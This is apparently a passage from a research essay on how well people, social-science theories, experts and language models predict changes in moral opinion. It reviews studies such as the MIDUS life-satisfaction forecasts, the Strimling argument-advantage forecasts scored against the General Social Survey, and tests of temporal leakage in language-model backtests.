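The clearest attempt to measure change, instead of relying on people's memories of it, concerns life satisfaction. In 2019 Harris and Busseri used three waves of the MIDUS survey, in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10. At the second wave participants predicted their rating ten years ahead, and nine years later they reported their actual rating. Of these participants, 36 percent had predicted too little change, 38 percent the right amount and 26 percent too much. Harris and Busseri concluded that the end-of-history illusion, the tendency to underestimate future change, does not describe most people.

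Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson replied in 2020 with an analysis of the same survey, in which people on average had predicted a smaller change than they experienced, especially from their forties to their early seventies. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, accepted this calculation. In their own sample of 2,390 people, the average predicted change was 0.82 points and the average experienced change was 0.97. They objected that comparing the sizes of changes ignores their direction. When they took direction into account, people in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected too much improvement, people in their seventies had expected too much decline, and people in their sixties were about right.

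The two sides can both be right about the same person. Someone who rates her life 7, expects to reach 8 and ends up at 5 has underestimated change, because she predicted one point and experienced two. She has also overestimated her future satisfaction by three points. The second error matters more for a forecasting test, because the researcher scores how far a forecast is from the outcome. A forecaster who predicts the right amount of change in the wrong direction can score worse than one who predicts no change.

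The disputed effect is also modest, at 0.15 points on an 11-point scale. Ordinary noise in a one-question rating would push it in the direction that Quoidbach and colleagues expect, because noise adds to experienced change but not to predicted change. Still, more people predicted too little change than too much, by 36 percent to 26, so the illusion is probably not purely an artefact. Life satisfaction is a judgment of how one's life is going, so people can expect it to rise because their circumstances will improve, without expecting to change their minds about anything.

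### Following the same people

The best evidence on values comes from *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017), which followed 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for the four months around their graduation. At the start, participants rated their personality and a ten-item version of the Schwartz values, and predicted the ratings they would give at the end. At the end, they gave their ratings again and tried to recall the first ones. Unlike Quoidbach and colleagues, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky could therefore compare predicted, actual and recalled change in the same people.

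People predicted less change than they later showed. The difference averaged 0.72 standard deviations across all measures, a fairly large effect, and it appeared for values as well as personality. People also recalled less change than had happened, by 0.51 standard deviations. If that holds over ten years, the original studies underestimated the error, because they compared predicted change with remembered change.

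Noise complicates this result too. Participants underestimated change on every measure except a ten-item personality questionnaire. Molouki and colleagues had retested both of their personality questionnaires in a separate sample after two weeks. The agreement was 0.80 for the five-item version, on which people appeared to underestimate change, and 0.92 for the ten-item version, on which they did not. Inconsistent answers would produce this pattern if they made up some of the "actual change". Molouki and colleagues do not give a retest figure for the values questionnaire. Four months or a year is also a short time for values to change.

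Random noise is less likely to explain the finding about direction, because it mostly cancels out in an average. For most measures, about half the participants' scores rose and about half fell, so the average change was near zero, yet people predicted that their scores would rise. In the first group, participants whose personality scores later fell (by 12 points out of 100) had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points, and those whose scores rose (by 13 points) had predicted a rise of about 8. For values, a rise meant rating a value as more important, which a separate sample had judged to be an improvement for nine of the ten values.

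Molouki and colleagues think people's forecasts may lean towards the person they hope to become. If so, self-forecasts of moral change will be biased towards participants' ideals. A participant who eats meat but admires vegetarians may give herself a good chance of agreeing with a verdict against eating meat by 2029, because she would like to be someone who does. Another who considers vegetarianism a fad will rule out agreeing, because she wouldn't see it as an improvement. Both would be reporting their present ideals, which the first survey already partly measures.

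### Projection bias

Economists have a related idea. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin described *projection bias* in 2003 as a systematic tendency to overestimate how far one's present preferences will last. A hungry shopper buys too much food because she plans the week's meals as if she would be this hungry all week. Unlike the end-of-history illusion, the idea does not depend on what people remember about their past. One can write it as a weighted average:

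forecast = (1 − λ) × later view + λ × present view

When λ is 0, the person foresees her later view correctly, and when λ is 1, she assumes it will match her present one. Of the 700 participants who did not agree with the meat verdict in 2027, 110 (about 16 percent) agree in 2029. If λ is one half, and agreement counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the 700 will on average give themselves an 8 percent chance of agreeing.

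A researcher who has both forecasts and outcomes can estimate λ and use it to correct later forecasts. She should test the correction on new participants, since it will always look good on the people it was fitted to. An estimate of λ also combines two errors, projecting present opinions onto the future and failing to allow for unsteady survey answers. In the example, only about 40 of the 110 converts had really changed their view, so a participant who correctly put her chance of being persuaded at 6 percent would seem to have projected her present opinion when she had only failed to allow for her unsteady answers. The researcher should therefore ask participants to predict their answer: "If we put this same question to you in March 2029, how likely are you to choose 'agree'?"

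### Forecasts about moral beliefs

Moral verdicts are more specific than values such as security and hedonism. The closest evidence on specific moral beliefs is the 2022 AI Safety Camp survey of about 1,000 Americans, which asked about eight issues, including abortion, incest and eating meat. More than 80 percent of participants thought it somewhat or very unlikely that they would change their mind on such a belief within ten years. Most also reported that they had not changed their minds in the previous ten, so the survey shows less sign of people expecting less change than they remember.

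People who predict that their values will change little may be roughly right about their settled opinions, since Kiley and Vaisey found little lasting change, but their forecasts would still miss much of the switching that surveys record. People also misremember their past moral views, so they may have changed even when they report that they haven't.

The survey also asked people what would change their minds. Most of those who thought early abortion was not immoral said they would still think so even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. On meat, some participants said they would change their view if animals had a human-like consciousness. These answers don't establish that moral beliefs are independent of facts, because the questions were hypothetical and nobody checked how participants respond to such evidence. The investigators also chose which facts to ask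 about. They used free-text answers from earlier versions of the questionnaire to pick facts that people cared about, but a participant's view could still rest on something else, such as a woman's right to decide about her own body.

The forecasting test treats answers like these as predictions about a reflection procedure that has not happened yet. A researcher using guided reflection can check them easily. Before the participants read anything, she asks how likely each of them is to agree with the verdict after reading the arguments, and a few days later she checks whether they do. If people who said that nothing would move them switch as often as the others, their statements of firmness are poor forecasts.

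### Events that nobody foresees

Even someone with perfect self-knowledge can't predict her later views if they depend on what happens in the world. *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) examines how accurately people forecast their emotional reactions to the election and its effects on their more enduring psychological traits. An election suits such a study because people know its date in advance but not its result.

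Stavrova et al. (2026), in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, measured actual changes in people's outlook. They surveyed the same Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, seven times from three weeks before the vote to sixteen weeks after it, and analysed 623 of them. After Donald Trump won, Democratic supporters became less optimistic, less trusting of institutions and more cynical about other people's motives. Republican supporters moved in the opposite direction. Liberals had trusted institutions more than conservatives did before the election, but conservatives trusted them more afterwards. The changes lasted up to four months, when the study ended.

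These are general attitudes, not moral verdicts, and an election may affect cynicism more than it affects views about meat. Still, a Democrat who tried in October 2024 to forecast her trust in institutions the following February first had to forecast who would win. If she gave each candidate a 50% chance, her best forecast might well have been little or no change, which would have been wrong whoever won. Averaging everyone together would hide these shifts, since the average stays the same when two equal-sized groups move equally far in opposite directions.

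The meat test has the same problem. The second survey opens on 1 March 2029, about sixteen weeks after the November 2028 presidential election, and Stavrova et al. kept finding effects for about that long. The researcher could postpone the survey until the summer, or she could ask for conditional forecasts, such as "How likely are you to agree if a Democrat wins?" and the same for a Republican, and score only the one whose condition came true. Conditional questions double the work for participants, and few people will have thought about how an election might affect their opinion of meat. They make more sense for verdicts about immigration or abortion, because candidates campaign on those issues.

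### Expecting to disagree with an AI adviser

Researchers can also ask people whether they expect to keep agreeing with the source of a verdict. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments that did this, each with about 1,000 British adults. Participants read a dilemma, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers will not find a group of people in hiding, and gave their own judgment. They then read a recommendation with a short justification, which some believed came from a human expert and others from an AI system. The recommendations and justifications were the same in both cases. Participants rated how far they trusted the adviser and whether they expected its advice on a different kind of moral problem to match their own view.

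Participants trusted the AI adviser less than the human one. Even those who agreed with the AI's recommendation expected less future agreement than people who had agreed with a human adviser. Myers and Everett interpret this as a sign that people regard good advice from an AI as more of a fluke than the same advice from a person. The effect was small in the first experiment and somewhat larger in the second. The AI advisers were only described to participants, so the effect reflects people's beliefs about AI in general, not their experience of a particular system.

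Participants were predicting what the adviser would say about another problem, not whether their own moral views would change. They could expect to disagree with it next time and still be sure that their own view of the crying baby would never change. No experiment of this kind seems to have asked people whether they would later reject a verdict they had accepted from an AI, or accept one they had rejected. The finding does give the researcher another reason to keep the source of the meat verdict from her participants, since distrust of AI could lower their forecasts as well as their answers.

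### Self-forecasts as a baseline

Self-forecasts belong in the test because they are easy to collect and are a fair baseline for the AI system. A system that can't predict people's later answers better than they can themselves hasn't shown special insight into what people will conclude after reflection. Self-forecasts may be better than critics of self-knowledge think. The table applies three kinds of self-forecast to the meat example, in which 110 people come to agree and 70 stop agreeing. It assumes that participants know only the average chance of switching among people who gave the same first answer.

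| What participants forecast | Predicted share agreeing in 2029 | Brier score for individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly the same answer as today | 30% | 0.180 |
| Half the true chance of switching | 32% | 0.155 |
| The true chance of switching | 34% | 0.146 |

The first row is the persistence baseline. People in the second row have a strong projection bias (λ of one half), yet their forecasts still remove about 14 percent of the baseline's error, compared with 19 percent for people who judge their chances correctly. Even biased self-forecasts can therefore be useful if people express them as probabilities, and averaging them gives a forecast for the whole population. Compared with the table, real participants will lose some accuracy because many will say 0 or 100 percent, but gain some because some know they are wavering.

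Asking people to forecast their later answers may influence those answers. A participant who has told a researcher that there is no chance she will ever agree with a verdict may feel bound to say the same two years later. The researcher can check for this by asking a random half of the sample to forecast and comparing the two halves in 2029. The researcher should ask everyone for their present answer first, because thinking about the future could alter it. The participants' forecasts are locked in the same record as the AI system's.

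A researcher should not use self-forecasts in place of the second survey, even when the wait is long and money is short. Suppose she asks people today whether they would agree with the verdict after two years of careful thought. If projection bias or the end-of-history illusion is even partly real, most people will answer with their present opinion, and a contested verdict will fail for the same reason it failed in the first survey. If they answer with their ideals, the verdict may pass without anybody having reflected on it. Either way, she would be scoring the AI system against what people now imagine they will think, without finding out whether they are right.

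## How well theories and experts predict changes in public moral opinion

A participant forecasting her own view of factory-farmed meat draws on what she knows about herself, while social scientists forecasting public opinion draw on how opinion has moved on many other issues. The best evidence on whether those past trends help comes from Strimling and colleagues, who registered forecasts of American opinion on 102 moral questions up to 2030. They have scored the forecasts once, against answers Americans gave between December 2020 and May 2021.

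### Moral argument theory

Eriksson and Strimling published the theory behind the forecasts in 2015 to explain why public opinion on moral issues tends to become more liberal. They started from moral foundations theory, in which psychologists sort moral arguments into a few kinds. Nearly everyone finds arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty relevant, but arguments about authority, loyalty and purity matter much less to liberals than to conservatives. People also tend to agree about which arguments support which side, even when they disagree about the issue. For example, people usually argue for gay marriage on grounds of fairness and liberty, and against it on grounds of purity and authority.

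Suppose that people occasionally hear an argument for the other side and change their mind if it is a kind that matters to them. Liberals will move towards the side with the widely accepted arguments more often than away from it. Conservatives are open to both sides' arguments, so they have no tendency of their own to favor either side. But as more liberals adopt one side, conservatives hear more of its arguments and gradually move the same way. A side's *argument advantage* is its lead in widely accepted arguments.

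Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set this out as a simple model. A share *q* of the population is liberal. At each step a person has a small chance *d* of hearing an argument for somebody else's opinion. If she disagrees with it and is conservative, she switches with probability *s*, whichever side the argument supports. If she is liberal, she switches to the advantaged side with probability *s*, but away from it only with probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. Let *l* be the share of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion and *m* the share of everybody who does. Combining their equations for the two groups gives

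change in *m* per step = *d* × *s* × *q* × *a* × *l* × (1 − *m*)

If there are no liberals or no advantage, opinion doesn't change. Otherwise the advantaged opinion spreads, and faster when the advantage is larger. As long as liberals and conservatives are not too far apart, it spreads slowly when few people hold it, fastest when about half do, and slowly again near 100 percent.

The evidence for the model's individual steps is mixed. Several experiments that exposed liberals and conservatives to different kinds of arguments did not consistently support the theory, though a recent one on a broader set of issues did. The model also treats the arguments as fixed and leaves out court rulings, wars and party leaders. Strimling and colleagues accept these simplifications because they expect the effects of single events to fade while arguments keep shifting opinion.

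### Surveying argument advantage

To measure the advantage, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, ask each participant a yes-or-no moral question. From a list with one argument of each kind, she ticks those that support her answer, then those she expects someone with the opposite answer to choose. Her score for the "yes" side is the share of the four widely accepted kinds that she ticked for "yes", minus the share that she ticked for "no".

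For the meat verdict, a participant might tick harm and violence as reasons to call the purchase wrong and liberty as a reason to call it acceptable, which would give a score of 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The researchers average these scores over about a hundred people. The average could range from −1 to 1, but for 27 questions from a long-running American election survey it ranged only from −0.24 to 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

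Participants don't seem to favor their own side much when they tick arguments, so the survey is probably not just an opinion poll. Liberals' and conservatives' scores had a correlation of 0.92 across the 27 questions, and Strimling and colleagues report nearly the same scores from people who agree with an opinion and people who reject it.

The meat verdict would still be an awkward case because the standard arguments are about people. One example is "someone is denied his or her rights", and a participant who doesn't think of a chicken as someone may leave the box empty. The measured advantage would then be small today and could grow if more people came to count animals, but the theory assumes that it stays the same. The survey also records only which kinds of argument people think apply, so a silly argument about fairness adds as much to the score as a good one.

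### The three forecasts

Strimling and colleagues compare three forecasts for each opinion. One is the persistence baseline, which they call the benchmark. The other two assume that the opinion drifts at a steady rate, and they measure the drift in logits. The logit of a share *y* is ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which is 0 at 50 percent and negative below it. Working in logits keeps every forecast between 0 and 100 percent. The formula is

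logit(forecast share) = logit(last measured share) + *c* × *τ*

where *τ* is the time since the last measurement and *c* is the drift. For the trend forecast, the researchers estimate *c* from past surveys on the same opinion. For the argument-advantage forecast, they calculate it as *c* = α + β × argument advantage. They found α and β by fitting a line through the past drifts of 97 opinions, which gave 0.00 and 0.24.

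The trend forecast needs no theory, but a trend estimated from a few surveys is noisy. The argument-advantage forecast uses the history of many opinions to estimate how fast an argument advantage changes public opinion, then relies on the argument survey for the opinion being forecast. It therefore also works for opinions with no earlier survey data, which will include many verdicts an AI system gives.

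The paper doesn't state the unit of *τ*, but a year fits its results. The 63 opinions in the study typically moved 6 or 7 points between 2010 and 2018. Over those eight years, an opinion starting at 50 percent with an advantage of 0.16 would move about 7.6 points if *τ* is in years, and about 3.8 if it is in two-year survey waves.

Suppose the meat verdict has an argument advantage of 0.15, which is an invented figure, and stands at 30 percent in March 2027. The logit of 0.30 is −0.847. The drift is 0.24 × 0.15 = 0.036 a year, so two years add 0.072, and a logit of −0.775 corresponds to 31.5 percent. Suppose also that earlier surveys had shown a drift of 0.020 a year. The three forecasts are then:

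| Forecast | Drift per year | March 2029 | March 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Trend | 0.020 | 30.9% | 34.4% |
| Argument advantage | 0.036 | 31.5% | 38.1% |

Over two years, the forecasts differ by less than the margin of error of about two and a half points on the measured change. Even with an advantage of 0.28, the highest of the 27 election-survey scores, the forecast for 2029 would be 32.9 percent. The AI system in the example predicted 36 percent, which requires about twice as much drift as that forecast. A forecaster who expects that much change in two years needs a specific reason, such as a political campaign.

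The estimated drift includes the effect of one generation replacing another, which the meat test leaves out, so participants' views would probably move a little less than the formula implies.

### Tests on past surveys

The opinion data come from the General Social Survey, which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run since 1972. It has taken place every two years since 1994, and for most of its history interviewers visited people at home. *Tracking US Social Change Over a Half-Century* (Marsden, Smith and Hout, 2020) describes the survey's samples as representative of American adults.

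Before they registered anything, Strimling and colleagues checked how well each method would have predicted opinion in 2018 from earlier starting points. They scored it by the mean squared error, the average squared gap in percentage points between forecast and survey:

| Starting year | Argument advantage | Trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| 2012 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
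| 2014 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 2016 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

Over eight years, the argument-advantage forecast cut the baseline's error by more than half. Over two years, it cut the error by about a quarter and matched the trend. Much of the two-year error is probably noise. If 1,000 people answer a question in each of two surveys and opinion is steady at 50 percent, sampling error alone gives the no-change forecast an expected squared error of 5.

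The back-tests used information that nobody had in 2010, so they are not real forecasts. The theory is from 2015, and the researchers surveyed people about the arguments after that. They also developed the theory to explain the same long liberal shift that the back-tests cover.

### The 2021 result

The researchers registered forecasts for all 102 opinions before NORC released its next data. They also registered their criterion for success, which was a smaller mean squared error than the no-change forecast. They said in advance that two years would probably be too short to separate argument advantage from trend.

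The pandemic then delayed the survey by about a year. The researchers moved the target from 2020 to 2021 and made the predicted changes 50 percent larger in logits, since three years had passed instead of two. The new survey included 60 of the 102 questions. The last column gives a later analysis, which they had not registered:

| Forecast | Mean squared error, 60 items | Direction right, 60 items | Mean squared error without 14 items |
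|---|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | 29.7 | 68% | 15.7 |
| Trend | 29.7 | 60% | 18.3 |
| No change | 32.7 | – | 21.3 |

The argument-advantage forecast succeeded by the registered criterion, with a difference from the no-change forecast of 2.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 4.7). The success was small, with a skill score of about 9 percent and a drop in the typical error from 5.7 points to 5.4. The theory did no better than extending past trends, and it explained 13 percent of the variation in the measured changes.

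In the registered comparison, the model tied with extending the trend, which is a known method. That result doesn't support Strimling's claim that the model did "considerably better than all known methods", quoted in *The triumph of secular individualism*, a press release from the researchers' own Institute for Futures Studies.

Another limitation is that the confidence interval allows for sampling error in the 2021 survey but not for the choice of questions. That choice matters because two questions, on spanking children and legalising marijuana, account for more than a third of the net gain over the no-change forecast, according to the researchers' breakdown by theme. Measured opinion on spanking moved almost 12 points in three years, and the argument-advantage forecast predicted about two of those points.

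The 68 percent figure for direction looks better. If the 60 questions were independent, random guessing would do that well less than one time in a hundred. But the questions overlap, with several on free speech and several on abortion, and a much simpler rule might have done as well. Baldassarri and Park, in *Was There a Culture War?*, find that Democrats and Republicans have both adopted more progressive views on moral issues, at different speeds. A forecaster could therefore predict that opinion will move toward whichever side liberals prefer. Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, found a correlation of 0.80 across 35 policies between a policy's argument advantage and how much more liberals supported it, so the argument rule and the liberal rule would usually agree. Strimling and colleagues did not include the liberal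 rule in their comparison, so one can't tell how much the argument surveys added to the knowledge that opinion was moving left. Neither rule would have predicted the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations in 2024.

Strimling and colleagues corrected the values of α and β after locking their predictions. This shifted all the predictions slightly, and the paper presents the corrected ones. The shift is too small to suggest manipulation, but a researcher who finds an error after locking should also score the original forecasts, so that readers can see whether the correction helped.

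### A survey that changed its method

The 2021 outcome is hard to interpret mainly because NORC could not send interviewers to people's homes. According to the *2016-2020 GSS Panel Methodological Primer*, NORC split the 2020 survey into two studies. One recontacted people who had taken part in 2016 or 2018. The other drew a new sample of addresses and asked people by mail to answer online. Strimling and colleagues used data from the new sample.

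The response rate fell from 60 percent in 2018 to 17 percent. It had been declining for decades, but much more slowly, from 79 percent in 1985 to 69 percent in 2014. People who fill in a long web questionnaire after getting a letter may differ from those who agree to an interview at home, and weighting by age or education corrects only some of the difference. The switch to a web form may also have changed people's answers by itself.

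The change of method could have helped or hurt the theory. Suppose that true support for an opinion stayed at 50 percent, but the online sample was more liberal and gave 54. The no-change forecast would miss by four points, while a forecast of 52 percent, based on an argument advantage, would miss by two and look more accurate even though opinion hadn't moved. If the online sample had been more conservative, the same forecast would have looked less accurate than the no-change forecast, again because of the sample. Strimling and colleagues say that they can't control for the change of method. They note that the no-change forecast had a larger error over the three years to 2021 (32.7) than over the four years to 2018 (22.9), which suggests that gradual change wasn't the only cause.

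NORC's repeat interviews could help because they show how the same individuals changed, which comes closer to measuring later endorsement. But for many participants, both the survey method and the year changed between interviews. A researcher planning a ten-year test can set a rule in advance for handling a change in survey method, such as one forced by a pandemic. For instance, she could use both methods at the second date and subtract the difference between their results before scoring.

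### Fourteen questions left out

The researchers also pointed to two events to explain the large errors. A police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, which set off nationwide protests, and supporters of Donald Trump attacked the Capitol in January 2021, while NORC was collecting the new answers. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without 14 questions about police violence, society's treatment of African Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who advocate a military takeover. The errors fell to 15.7 for argument advantage, 18.3 for trend and 21.3 for no change. The argument-advantage forecast now got the direction right for 76 percent of the questions, compared with 61 percent for trend, and explained 39 percent of the variation instead of 13.

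The reasoning for dropping the 14 questions is plausible, and other researchers had already documented a shift in opinion about the police after the protests. But the result is much weaker evidence than the registered one. The researchers chose the questions after seeing the outcomes, and the trend forecast had been more accurate than argument advantage on all four themes, so dropping those questions was bound to put argument advantage ahead. The published averages imply that on these questions, where opinion moved most abruptly, argument advantage had a larger error (about 76) than the no-change forecast (about 70) or the trend forecast (about 67).

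A forecaster can't know in advance which questions the news will affect. To test whether arguments slowly push opinion in one direction, it makes sense to leave out shocks, provided that someone decides beforehand how to identify them. For example, an outside panel that has not seen the survey results could name the affected questions. To measure how well anyone can forecast opinion, the first set of figures is the right one, because shocks are part of what makes forecasting difficult.

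### Forecasts still waiting for a score

Strimling and colleagues expected the gap between argument advantage and trend to show up from 2022 onwards, when arguments, which change opinion slowly, would have had more time to work. They published forecasts for every second year up to 2030. The General Social Survey has since collected data in 2022 and 2024, but as of October 2026 no published scoring of the forecasts against either wave has turned up. The forecasts, data and code are public, so anyone could score them.

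A second scoring could also check calibration. *Supplementary Table 1. Forecasts 2020* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) gives each forecast a 50 percent prediction interval, so about half of the outcomes should fall inside their intervals. If far fewer do, the researchers were too confident about how steadily opinion moves, even if their average error is still smaller than the baseline's.

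### Past change in 94 societies

In the 2025 paper that contains the model, Strimling and colleagues tested the theory on a much wider scale, but only on past change. They used data from two international survey programmes to estimate how opinion on each of 33 moral issues had moved in up to 94 societies. They also asked 965 people in the United States and Greece which arguments support each side. The scores based on the American and Greek answers were almost identical, which matters because the researchers applied the same scores to every society.

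In the preregistered analysis, the correlation between argument advantage and the speed of change was 0.87 for ten issues from one programme and 0.54 for fifteen from the other. The second figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.83. Across all 33 issues, the correlation was 0.63. Change was also faster in societies where people rely less on authority, loyalty and purity, as the theory implies. In the earlier study of 35 American policies, argument advantage had a correlation of 0.79 with past trends. Support for legal abortion on request, which has an argument advantage, rose from 35 percent in 1978 to 52 percent in 2018, while support for removing books about homosexuality from libraries fell from 40 percent in 1974 to 14 percent.

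The theory clearly got some changes wrong. Arguments about fairness and liberty strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, yet support for this fell. The researchers suggest that this happened because the number of migrants grew and people became worried about the consequences, which such arguments don't capture. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly across the countries with data, although the arguments are against it.

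The researchers preregistered the argument survey and the main analysis, but the opinion changes had already happened and the data were public. The 2025 paper cites the 2022 forecasts as evidence that the theory can predict changes nobody has seen yet.

The most useful result for a forecaster may be that opinion moving in one direction in many countries tends to keep moving that way, a finding that hardly depends on the theory. Across 25 issues with at least three measurements, the researchers found a correlation of 0.66 between the speed of change in an earlier period and in a later one. A test of AI forecasts should therefore include a trend forecast wherever past surveys exist, because an AI system that beats only the persistence baseline may have learned no more than which way opinion was already going.

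### Psychologists and laypeople

Experts could in principle do better than a formula, because they can take account of events. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues tested this in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments*. In April and May 2020, when journalists were asking psychologists how the pandemic would change society, the researchers asked 717 scientists, about 80 percent of them psychologists, and 394 other Americans to predict how much matters such as depression, trust and political polarisation would change in the United States. They compared the predictions with large national surveys and official statistics six months and a year later.

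After six months, the scientists had predicted the direction of change correctly 50.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from chance. After a year, with data for only five topics, their accuracy was 35.1 percent. They did well on some topics, such as depression, which 89 percent correctly expected to rise. But only 13 percent were right about life satisfaction, because most expected it to fall. On the topics closest to moral opinion, 50 percent were right about traditional values, 35 percent about individualism and 42 percent about concern for climate change.

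The American public predicted about as well as the scientists, and the data favoured no difference between the groups by a factor of 95. Scientists who reported expertise in a topic were no better at predicting it. To their credit, the scientists were less confident than the public. In both groups, more confident people got the direction right more often but exaggerated the size of the change.

Critics can object that the pandemic was unusually hard to forecast and that most of the scientists answered quickly, without a model or past data. There were also only ten topics, so the averages depend heavily on which topics had good data. Most forecasters shared the same expectation about each topic, so hundreds of them could be wrong together. Hutcherson and colleagues doubt that the forecasts were self-defeating, with policymakers heeding the warnings and preventing the harms. In the autumn of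 2020 they asked new groups to estimate the changes of the previous six months, and the scientists were right only 51.9 percent of the time. If good policy had averted the harms, people looking back should have reported milder changes, but they reported more extreme ones.

The poor performance in hindsight suggests that experts' trouble is partly with knowing what has already happened. Forecasters can avoid relying on memory by using past data. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) reports on tournaments run by the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, in which teams of researchers received past data and forecast social trends month by month. On average, the teams did no better than simple statistical models, though those that based their forecasts on past data and used simpler models tended to do better. Experts may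 still be useful forecasters of moral endorsement, but a panel of psychologists is not a demanding standard for the AI system in the meat example. Readers might still see it as one. When Hutcherson and colleagues asked 203 Americans whom they expected to predict the social effects of the pandemic accurately, psychologists ranked near the top of ten groups.

### Expecting others to come round

Forecasters of moral opinion also take sides on the questions they forecast, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with crime or birth rates. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, found that people tend to expect others' views to move towards their own. People on opposite sides of an issue therefore tend to make conflicting forecasts, which can't all be right.

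Supporters of the meat verdict will tend to predict more converts than opponents do, so a simple average of the forecasts will lean towards the outcome most forecasters want. The researcher can record each forecaster's own view and compare the errors of the two sides. She can check the AI system for the same bias by asking it to forecast opinion on claims it rejects as well as on its own verdicts. If it always predicts that people will move towards its position, its forecasts may rest on the assumption that it is right and that others will come to see this.

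People also misjudge the trends they might use to correct themselves. *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change* (Mastroianni and Dana, 2022) compared Americans' beliefs about how public opinion had changed with decades of survey results. People were often wrong, largely because they thought past opinion was more conservative than it was. Someone who believes this will overestimate the liberal trend and may extend it into the future. Giving forecasters the actual survey history before they answer would remove that mistake. If the AI system has the same figures, access to them can't explain any advantage it still shows.

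## How well language models predict changes in moral opinion

Researchers have tested language models on forecasts like the AI system's in the meat example. A model can predict what people say now, how their answers will change over the years, or what they would conclude after reading and discussing, and these tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Most of the evidence is about present opinion. A few studies test predictions of change over time, usually over years that the models' training data already cover. Very little evidence is about what people would conclude after reading and discussion.

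### Present opinion

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares three ways of asking a model about a population, using 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered a user from a given country, played a person from that country, or forecast in the third person how people there would answer. For three of the four models, forecasting did the most to bring the answers closer to those of real people. The gains were mainly on religion, gender roles and material values connected with work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

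Language models can predict opinion badly when they role-play survey respondents. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol play 640 invented Koreans, each with a detailed profile, and choose between two positions on eight policy questions. The share choosing a position differed from real surveys by 31 percentage points on average. Answering "50 percent" every time would have missed by only 9. The simulated people were also too alike, and the model did no better than chance at telling which groups favoured a policy more. Five other models did little better.

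The forecasting test in the meat example avoids this problem because the researcher asks the AI system for a percentage. She should not have it answer as 1,000 different Americans and count the answers.

Some accurate predictions of present opinion may come partly from memorised survey results. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tests four models on a survey that was already public when the training data of three of them ended. The researchers reasoned that memorised answers would match the survey almost exactly, and they altered the prompts to distinguish recall from inference. Memorisation matters less here than in a test of predicting change, because someone who wants to know what people think today has little reason to care whether the model recalled or inferred the answer.

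### A forecast from 2010 to 2024

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026), which proposes treating AI alignment partly as a forecasting problem, provides the most direct test of drift in opinion. For each question from the General Social Survey, a language model received the past percentages and a description, then predicted one number. In the longest test, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, started from 2010 and forecast 2024 for 16 questions.

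Its average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for the persistence baseline, which gives a skill score of about 30 percent. These are six of the 16:

| Question | 2010 | Forecast for 2024 | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spends too little on health | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Legal abortion for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| Government spends too little on racial issues | 34% | 37% | 51% |
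| Opposes the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |
| Most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |

The model predicted a change of only two or three points on 14 of the 16 questions. The two exceptions, health spending and marijuana, account for almost half of its advantage over the baseline. Its predicted changes averaged about 4 points and the real ones about 9, so it mostly made small adjustments to the last figure in the right direction.

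According to the text, the model got the direction right on 15 questions, but the accompanying table shows two misses, which leaves 14. Opposition to the death penalty rose when the model had predicted a fall, and the share of self-described liberals ended where it began when the model had predicted a small rise. The preprint labels one answer to each question as the liberal or progressive one, and a forecaster who always predicted a rise in that answer would have got 13 right.

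Ghenis lists 17 questions in his methods, and the one missing from this table is about same-sex relations. He also acknowledges that opinion had already shown some change on every question he tested, which may make the models look more accurate than they are. The persistence baseline does worst on questions like these, and Strimling and colleagues found that extending past trends beat it over eight years.

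### Training-data leakage

The 2010 test doesn't isolate predictive ability, because the model's training data ran to September 2021. By then, the General Social Survey had published its results up to 2018, so the model may have seen how opinion moved during the first eight of the 14 years. Researchers call this temporal leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model may recall the outcome of a question that resolved before its training cutoff, but has to reason about questions that resolve later.

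*TEMPO* (2026) describes leakage as the use of general knowledge from a later period, not the reproduction of particular texts. For example, a model trained on text about states legalising marijuana in the 2010s can guess that support rose, even if its training data included no polls.

The forecasts suggest that the leak was fairly small. In 2018, 50 percent of Americans supported legal abortion for any reason, 56 percent thought the government spent too little on racial issues and 37 percent opposed the death penalty. The model's forecasts for 2024 were 46, 37 and 30 percent. Repeating the 2018 figures would have been more accurate on all three. Leakage may still explain the two large changes it got roughly right.

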